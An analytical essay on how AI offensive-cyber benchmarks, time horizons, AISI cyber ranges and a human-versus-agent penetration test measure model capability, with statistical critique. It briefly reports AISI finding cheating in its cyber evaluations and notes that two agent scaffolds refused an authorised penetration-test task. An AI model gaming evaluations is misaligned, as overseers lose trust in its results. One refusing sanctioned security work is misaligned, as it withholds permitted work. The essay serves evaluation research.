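Many organisations pay bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 25 real systems containing 40 vulnerabilities with bounties of $10 to $30,485, and made three tasks from each vulnerability. In the Detect task, the agent gets the system with no hints and must find and exploit a vulnerability. Its exploit counts if it works on the current system but fails once the testers apply the fix for a known vulnerability, or if it visibly damages the system, for instance by making the server unavailable. In the Exploit task, the agent gets a report describing the vulnerability and must exploit it. In the Patch task, it must write a fix that blocks the testers' own exploit without breaking the system's normal functions.

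With up to three attempts per task, the best 2025 agents scored 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch, though no single agent led on all three. Finding the bug was by far the hardest task, and benchmarks that tell the agent where the bug is don't test it.

A bounty shows that at least one person found the bug and that its owner considered the report worth paying for. It is a rather poor measure of difficulty, because the amount also depends on how much harm the bug could do and how much money the organisation has. Three of the agents each found two of the 40 bugs, yet the bounties for those bugs came to $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. This difference doesn't mean that the third agent was more than twice as skilled as the first. The bounty also doesn't account for hunters who searched the same system and found nothing, so we can't use it to work out what an average hunter would have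 earned.

### From a crash to a working exploit

All the benchmarks above except CyberGym require some kind of working attack, but few of their tasks involve the defences of a modern browser or operating system. Anthropic tested this harder kind of exploitation in two internal experiments, which Carlini and colleagues described in April.

The first test used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. The team ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it could cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program executes next). Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. If each crash counts in only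 one tier, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many tier 1 and 2 crashes as each older model. The more important change was at tier 5, which neither older model reached. Still, Mythos Preview reached tier 5 in only about one run in 700, and no human team has tried the same entry points.

The second experiment used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards an exploit. The figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of different bugs exploited. The test harness left out the browser's sandbox, which separates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits could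 not have taken over a Firefox user's machine on their own.

The improvement is real, but I would not put much weight on the ratio of about 90 to 1, because it would have halved if Opus 4.6 had succeeded two more times by luck. The test also has no human baseline.

### ExploitBench: how far up the ladder

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Mythos Preview was released, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough for it. Academics published two harder ones in May.

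*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 patched bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with V8's own defences left on. The agent gets the vulnerable code, a description of the bug and the fix, and has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. The benchmark scores 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and uses programs to check each one. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory that should be out of reach, the grader places a random number there and checks whether the agent can return it, so the agent can't earn credit just by claiming success.

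Eight of the nine models were publicly available. They usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but almost never got past V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 bugs to run code of its choice, succeeding in at least one of three attempts on each. GPT-5.5 did so with one bug, and only when using OpenAI's own command-line tool. Cheng and colleagues later reported 21 for Mythos Preview after adding a second set of three attempts, in which the scaffold prompted the model as it worked. They also mentioned another model with two successes on the public scoreboard. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

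The human reference is again a bounty, the $10,000 that Google offers to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these bugs. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three attempts at all 41 bugs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each bug that it exploited. That is well below $10,000, but the bounty is what Google will pay, not what the work costs a researcher. The researcher also has to beat her competitors and attack the version of V8 in use at the time. The bounty is the same for every bug, so it doesn't show which ones experts find hard.

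One case from this benchmark comes closer to a direct comparison with human experts. The public exploits for one of the bugs worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Lee and another expert, who had written an earlier exploit, had once discussed the same plan but quickly dismissed it as too complex. This is better evidence of surpassing experts than most of the scores in this section, because we know who the experts were and what they thought of the problem. But it is a single bug, chosen because the result was impressive, and the experts had decided against trying the plan rather than trying it and failing.

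### ExploitGym: who is ahead depends on the count

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of targets, with 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a protected flag. Another AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended bug. The standard defences were off in the main test.

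| Tasks solved, out of 898 unless stated | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the intended bug | 157 | 120 |
| Through any bug | 226 | 210 |
| Through the intended bug, Linux kernel only (of 193) | 12 | 22 |
| Through the intended bug, rerun with defences on | 45 | 21 |

Mythos Preview leads clearly on the official score, but its lead almost disappears if any route to the flag counts, and it has fewer successes than GPT-5.5 on the kernel. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter rule because it allows a controlled comparison and because agents may already know about other flaws in old software. The looser count may matter more to someone worried about attacks, since an attacker can use any bug that works. The last row is a minimum, because the team reran only the tasks that a model had already solved without the defences.

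Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview tests on this benchmark. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models had identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Only one judge, a Claude model, checked its successes, while most other results had two judges. In a check against human reviewers, that judge wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated bug. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking. I can't estimate the effect of the extra instructions.

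ExploitGym has no human reference. Many of its bugs may be impossible to exploit, and the benchmark doesn't include a known exploit for each one, so even a perfect expert might not solve all 898 tasks. The tested models together solved 239, counting some longer runs. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17% of all the tasks but 66% of those solved by any tested model. A team of specialists might solve 150 or 400, and without that number we can't tell how the model compares with people.

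### Tasks that people have already done

Cybench includes only tasks that at least one team solved in competition, and BountyBench includes only vulnerabilities that bounty hunters found. People as a group therefore score 100% on both, and a model can at best match them. A model could still outscore any individual, but neither benchmark records any individual's score on the full set.

The April searches had the opposite bias, since they could find only bugs that people had missed. A fair test would need tasks chosen before either side had tried them.

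### Saturation and memorised answers

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the benchmarks Anthropic had relied on, which is one reason they turned to zero-days. On the lowest tier of ExploitBench, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, reached the faulty code for 40 of the 41 bugs, and Mythos Preview reached it for all 41. Judged by that tier alone, the two models would seem about equally good at attacking browsers.

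A perfect score also leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. A model that would solve 93% of all puzzles like those in Cybench has about a 5% chance of getting all 40 right (0.93^40). If an expert and a model both score 40 out of 40, either could be far better than the other at harder puzzles. Saturation therefore shows that a model is competent at a certain level of task, but not how it ranks among people at that level or above.

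Memorised answers can also make a score too high at any level. The Cybench paper, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a case from another CTF benchmark. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals, then scored zero on the 2023 finals, held after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, but a drop to zero makes it difficult to trust the first result. Published walkthroughs are a likely source of memorised answers, and Mythos Preview cited some when exploiting known Linux flaws. Human experts read walkthroughs too, so the important question is whether the skill carries over to a bug that nobody has written about.

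Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym for memorisation by comparing each model's success rate on bugs disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier bugs and 12.5% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models they tested, but GPT-4.1 had solved only eight of the 142 newer bugs, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The test also can't be used on a model whose training data runs to the end of 2025, because CyberGym's newest bug dates from April of that year.

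Testing models only on new tasks helps rule out memory, but there are never many such tasks. In May, Cheng and colleagues tested models on SCONE-bench, a set of flawed smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). They kept only attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest date in any tested model's training data, which left 12. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Memory probably didn't help, but the number of contracts exploited had already reached its maximum, and one or two contracts accounted for much of the gap in dollars. Real attackers had also exploited all 12, so here too a perfect score only matches what people had done.

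### Planting bugs to measure recall

None of these benchmarks measures recall very well. CyberGym without descriptions and BountyBench's Detect task come closest, since both record whether an agent finds a known bug unaided. But the agent can stop after finding one bug, and it may get no credit for a real bug that isn't on the testers' list.

CyberGym provides data for trying the previous section's method of estimating a total from two overlapping searches. Wang and colleagues also ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both found. The formula gives 7 × 22 / 4, or about 39 bugs in total, which would mean GPT-5 found more than half of them. That estimate now looks much too low. Within a year, Mythos Preview caused nearly 600 crashes in about a thousand projects from the same service, though some of those crashes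 probably share a cause and many may be harmless. The two OpenAI models probably found many of the same easy bugs, which increased the overlap and lowered the estimate.

Testers don't need the estimate if they plant the bugs themselves. They add, say, 50 new vulnerabilities to a real program and keep the list secret. If a model finds 35, its recall on the planted bugs is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The model can't have memorised the bugs, and experts can search the same program under the same conditions. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, used planted bugs in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems that ended in August 2025.

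The weakness is that planted bugs may not resemble real ones. A recently written flaw may stand out from the surrounding code, which would make recall look too high. Testers are also limited to the kinds of bug they can think of, and they would struggle to invent one as accidental as the OpenBSD flaw. They can partly check how realistic the planted bugs are by mixing in real bugs that have been fixed but never publicised. If a model finds 70% of the planted bugs and 30% of the real ones, the planted ones were too easy.

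## Tests timed against human experts

Even a test with planted bugs produces only a percentage score, which is hard to compare with human ability until experts have taken the same test. METR, a research non-profit, proposed a measure called the time horizon that includes this comparison. Testers time skilled people on each task, find the task length at which a model starts to fail, and report that length in expert hours as the model's ability. AISI has adopted the measure for cybersecurity and used it on Mythos Preview.

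### How to compute a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who timed professionals on software tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours. They took a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. (For attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours.) They then ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

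success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log2 H − log2 t)))

Here t is the expert time for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the H and b that best match the model's successes and failures.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.7), or about 0.50.

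| Expert time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on tasks ln 4 / 0.7 = 1.98 halvings shorter than its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2^(−1.98), or about a quarter, of its 50% horizon. A company could truthfully describe this model as having a four-hour horizon or a one-hour horizon, so the number means little without the success rate. The example is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

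The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks hardly got harder for models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that security tasks follow the same pattern. If they do, a small gain in skill could greatly lengthen a model's horizon within that range.

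### AISI's human timings and doubling times

AISI computes horizons from its suite of CTFs. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count 71 tasks in the suite, so probably around 25 have real timings. METR's original study had human timings for 148 of 169 tasks.

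Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or longer, and AISI has few human timings for them, understandably, since each attempt takes at least a day of an expert's time. But this means the data are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

If all the experts' time estimates were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. If the experts overestimated only the long tasks, recent models' horizons would be too long while older models' stayed about right, so growth would look faster than it was.

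AISI reports 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

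AISI fitted this trend to a small number of models, but the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was dropped. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Because METR used different tasks and people, that agreement makes rapid growth more credible, though it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in any one model's time horizon.

### When a model solves the longest tasks

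Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, performed well above both trend lines, but AISI could not measure by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

A logistic fit needs failures to show where the success rate falls. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so if a model succeeds even at that length, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours may fit the data almost equally well. AISI's error bars for the two models therefore extend very far upwards. The token limit keeps some failures in the data. Without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. AISI later estimated that raising the limit to 50 million tokens makes the horizon of the best models about seven times as long.

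Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 80% of all eight-hour security tasks, and so had an 80% horizon of eight hours, would still have about a 26% chance (0.8^6) of solving all six in a random selection. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Other security horizons

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a larger study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated that models' 50% horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

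An earlier study found a similar growth rate but a much shorter horizon. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, described work from June 2025 that used five benchmarks and gave a doubling time of about five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Eight months of growth at the Lyptus rate would have raised that to about 16 minutes, which is still far below three hours.

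The two studies' horizons differ by more than tenfold, and models probably didn't improve that much in eight months. The studies used different tasks and human times, and Peters gave models only one attempt, which he considered a limitation. The gap is a good reason not to compare horizons from different studies. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in their trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. But a company claiming that its model can do "three hours of expert work" is relying on that model's horizon, which is less reliable than the trend.

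### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start and allows up to 100 million tokens per run. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI doesn't use the ranges to calculate time horizons because two are too few.

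In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful runs had 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little past halfway. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range.

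Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic's partners received the same checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. All of these counts depend on what AISI accepts as a fair run, and in July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

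AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours, a figure journalists often repeat. AISI's report on the April test doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate or mention timing anyone as they attacked the network. The completed runs are impressive whether the true figure is 10 hours or 40, but a claim that the model did "20 hours of expert work" is accurate only if the estimate is.

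### What ten runs can show

AISI's three successes in ten runs give an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The result is reasonably compatible with any rate in that range, from failing on almost every attempt to succeeding on most of them.

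The improvement from 3 to 6 successes could easily be luck. The interval for 6 of 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 of 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

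The same caution applies to the comparison between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which completed none of its ten runs. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The average number of steps completed is stronger evidence because it also counts progress in unsuccessful runs. But it is weaker than 320 independent results would be, since a model that gets stuck early in a run may never reach the later steps.

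Completion rates on a long chain of steps can also exaggerate small changes in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one chance at each, it would complete the range 30% of the time with a success rate of 96.3% per step, and 60% of the time with a rate of 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can usually retry them, but a model that completes the range twice as often may still be only slightly better at the individual steps.

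### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and AISI noted that models aren't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

These ranges don't penalize attackers for setting off alerts, which affects what a 30% success rate means. If an attacker can keep trying after a failure, five independent runs give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). If defenders notice the first failed run and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. Scores on these ranges also don't reflect a human professional's skill at working slowly to avoid attention. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* makes the related point that tests of attack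 alone leave out the help AI may give defenders.

The ranges are also short compared with real operations. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, estimates that a complete offensive operation takes an expert weeks or months of effort. A 20-hour test can show that a model does that much of the work without help, but not whether it would do the rest equally well or lose track of what it had already tried.

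### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which represents the network of a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, including automated protection on its machines. Its designers also planted no route through it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

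OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate, so this result separates the models far more clearly than 3 against 6 did. The result also surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

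According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve them. But the test was easier than AISI had planned. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, and AISI had switched off one important Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. The findings are therefore a minimum only for what the models can do in that easier version of the network.

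No security team watched the network, either. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

Zero Energy is strong evidence of progress since April, but weaker evidence about how models compare with people. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Help Net Security gives no expert time for comparison. The five months cited in many news reports is how long AISI took to design, build and secure the range, which doesn't show how long an expert would need to break into it.

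Researchers have also started to publish ranges that anyone can run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, combines attacks on websites with movement through networks like those of a company, and some of its tasks require getting past a machine's own defences. An open range makes it easier for anyone outside a government institute to give people the same test.

### Why expert hours don't give a rank

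A time horizon measures how long a task takes the people who succeed at it, not how many people can succeed. Suppose 100 penetration testers attempt two tasks. All 100 complete the first and only five complete the second, but the successful attempts average 20 hours on each. Both count as 20-hour tasks because the method ignores failed attempts. Yet a model that reliably solves the first has matched ordinary professionals, while one that reliably solves the second can do something 95% of them could not.

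Human attempts often fail. On the longer tasks in METR's original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. A model that succeeds half the time is therefore not being compared with human experts who always succeed.

Task length is an imperfect guide to difficulty for models as well. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Its scores for Mythos Preview may be an example. The model solved 73% of the expert-level CTFs in April, but in May it solved all of the longest tasks with a much smaller token budget. The May test used the newer checkpoint, which could explain the difference. If it doesn't, the tasks the model failed were not the ones that take people longest.

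The horizon also depends on which people the testers time, because slower experts give the model a longer horizon. On a few tasks from METR's own software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model that can do half of the tasks that take a maintainer one hour could therefore have a horizon of one hour if the testers time maintainers, or 5 to 18 hours if they time contractors. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports the same problem in a hacking competition, where the estimated horizon changed with the share of top human teams that counted as experts.

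As with Cybench's first solve times, the calculation doesn't include the model's own speed, so a long horizon isn't evidence that a model is faster than people.

AISI could come much closer to ranking the model against human experts by giving 20 penetration testers the same access to The Last Ones and a fixed time limit. It could then compare the share who finish with the result for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 runs.

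## Experts and agents on the same target

Researchers seldom test people and agents on the same task. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on security agents, found that about 12% of papers compare agents with humans, while more than twice as many compare one agent with another. One exception is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025), a study from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI. Ten professional penetration testers and several agents worked on the same live network, and the best agent outscored nine of the ten people.

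### The network, the people and the agents

The target was a university computer science network with about 8,000 machines. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies it as Stanford's. The network was in daily use, and the researchers added no machines for the test. Everyone started with a student's level of access. The people had four days, and the researchers asked each of them to work at least ten hours for a flat $2,000.

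The researchers recruited participants through referrals and calls in security communities. Seven of the ten had found CVEs in software with thousands to millions of users, and one of those seven ran a penetration testing firm. They rated their own hacking skill between 6 and 8 on a scale where 10 meant "Global Expert". They were capable working professionals, but probably not the "most skilled humans" whom Anthropic excluded from its claim.

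The main agent was ARTEMIS, a scaffold that the researchers built for the study. Its supervisor model keeps a task list and runs up to eight helper agents at a time to investigate whatever looks promising. A separate step tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 for everything. The other, the mixed-model version, alternated between five supervisor models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Each version ran once for 16 hours, and only the first ten hours counted.

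Lin and colleagues also tried five existing scaffolds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent, the agent from the Cybench paper, both found vulnerabilities. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early, so these three found nothing.

### Second place, and how the score produced it

Each valid vulnerability earned points for severity and technical complexity. A critical flaw was worth 8 severity points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. Complexity was the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it, each rated from 1 to 10. If a participant confirmed the flaw but did not exploit it, the exploitation score was multiplied by −0.2. For example, a critical flaw with a detection difficulty of 2 and an exploitation difficulty of 5 earned 15 points if the participant exploited it (2 + 5 + 8) and 9 points if the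 participant only confirmed it (2 − 1 + 8).

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second in total points, but its place depends on what you count:

| Measure | Mixed-model ARTEMIS | Best person | Its place among the ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 95.2 | 111.4 | 2nd |
| Severity | 54 | 64 | 2nd |
| Complexity | 41.2 | 67.4 | 3rd |
| Valid findings | 9 | 13 | 3rd |
| Share of submissions that were valid | 82% | 100% | 10th of 11 |

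The agent could easily have placed lower than second. The next person had 90.0 points, so the agent would have fallen to third or lower if the reviewers had rejected any one of its five critical findings. It would also have come third if severity had counted double. The published scores may also contain an error. The appendix lists six critical flaws for participant P4, which would bring P4's severity score to 72, but the ranking gives 64. With the extra eight points, P4 would have been 1.4 points behind the agent. None of these changes moves the agent far down the ranking, so "better than most of these ten people" is a safer summary than "second".

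The ten people together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, while the agent submitted nine valid ones. It is fairer to compare the agent with the average person, who submitted 6.9 valid findings. Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, and only one or two people found most of the others. The agent found at most nine of the 49, a recall of at most about 18%, so a university that relied on it alone would have missed at least 40 flaws that people found.

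Six of the human experts broke into a server through its modern management page, but none got into an older server with the same weakness because their browsers could not load its outdated page. Both versions of the ARTEMIS agent got in from the command line.

### GPT-5 in three scaffolds

GPT-5 ran in ARTEMIS, Codex and CyAgent, with very different results.

| Scaffold | Score | People it outscored | Running time |
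|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 of 10 | 10 hours counted |
| Codex | 38.6 | 2 of 10 | 17 minutes |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | None | Under 2 hours |

A company could therefore report that GPT-5 beats half of these professionals or that it beats none of them. Part of the difference is how long each scaffold keeps working. Codex collected its 38.6 points in 17 minutes and then stopped, although it had hours left. ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and starts a new session, so it can continue much longer. Each scaffold was run only once, so some of the gap could be luck, but the difference between 53.2 and 19.4 is probably too large for luck to be the main explanation.

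This effect would not have shown up on a standard benchmark. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench tasks when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference of about one task. Lin and colleagues had expected little improvement there, because ARTEMIS helps a model plan long tasks in a large network but doesn't add to its knowledge of security.

They are less convincing when they attribute the mixed-model version's 42-point lead over the GPT-5 version to Claude Sonnet 4 knowing more about security than GPT-5. The two versions also had different supervisors, and when the two models ran in CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 led by only 23.6 to 19.4. On Cybench, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in the same scaffold. I think the variety of supervisors is at least as likely an explanation.

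### What ARTEMIS missed or got wrong

The researchers chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then tested whether the GPT-5 version could find each one with five levels of hint. The strongest hints described the flaw in some detail, and the weakest only named the machine. Each attempt lasted up to two hours.

ARTEMIS found each of the four vulnerabilities at least once and succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts. It succeeded in seven of the 12 attempts with the three strongest levels of hint, and in one of the eight with the two weakest. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had trouble recognising vulnerabilities rather than carrying out the technical steps. That is plausible, but the trials are too few to show how much each level of hint helped. The agent found one flaw with a low level of hint but missed it with a medium one, probably by chance.

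Security researchers tested 2025 models on ten web challenges. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* reports that agents solved nine, but Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* found that they did worse in a more realistic setting with less direction. An agent that can exploit a flaw only after someone points it out could still save an expert a lot of time.

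One of the flaws that ARTEMIS missed on the university network was easy for people to find. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-access page. ARTEMIS had difficulty with graphical pages, so it looked up known problems with the software, reported some minor ones and moved on.

ARTEMIS also raised false alarms more often than the people did. The people had 69 valid submissions out of 71, the mixed-model version of ARTEMIS had nine out of 11, and the GPT-5 version had six out of 11, though one of its five invalid submissions was a duplicate rather than a false alarm. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

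### Which agent cost $18 an hour

The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which scored lower than half of the human participants. The mixed-model version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

Cost per valid finding is a more useful comparison. Over the ten hours that counted, the mixed-model version cost about $66 per valid finding and the GPT-5 version about $30. At $60 an hour for ten hours, the average person would cost $87 per valid finding. The top scorer, P1, would cost $46, and P1's findings were on average more complex than the agent's. The human rate is based on an average salary, and a client would pay a consulting firm more, but the agents' costs also leave out the researcher who watched every run and the IT employee who monitored the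 network.

All the models in the study date from 2025. The version Lin and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the same models and ranking, so the study doesn't show where Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Cyber would have placed. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that newer models would do considerably better.

### How much ten people can show

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. If the ten people were a random sample of a larger population of professionals, the calculation used for AISI's ten runs would give a 95% confidence interval for the share of that population that the agent would outscore. The interval is about 56% to nearly 100% for the agent that beat nine of the ten, and 19% to 81% for the GPT-5 version, which beat five.

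A claim about the top of a profession needs far more people. If a model really beat only 99% of experts, it would beat n randomly chosen experts in a row with probability 0.99^n. This probability falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So to show with 95% confidence that a model beats at least 99% of experts, it has to beat 299 of them without a single loss. Weaker claims need fewer:

| Share of experts the model supposedly beats | Experts it must beat without a loss |
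|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 |
| At least 75% | 11 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

If the model loses once, the last figure rises to 473. Paying 299 experts the $2,000 that each participant received would cost about $600,000. That is less than 1% of the usage credits Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners, so money isn't the main obstacle. Finding 299 willing experts would be harder, and they could not all search one live network, because the owner would want to fix the flaws before everyone had finished.

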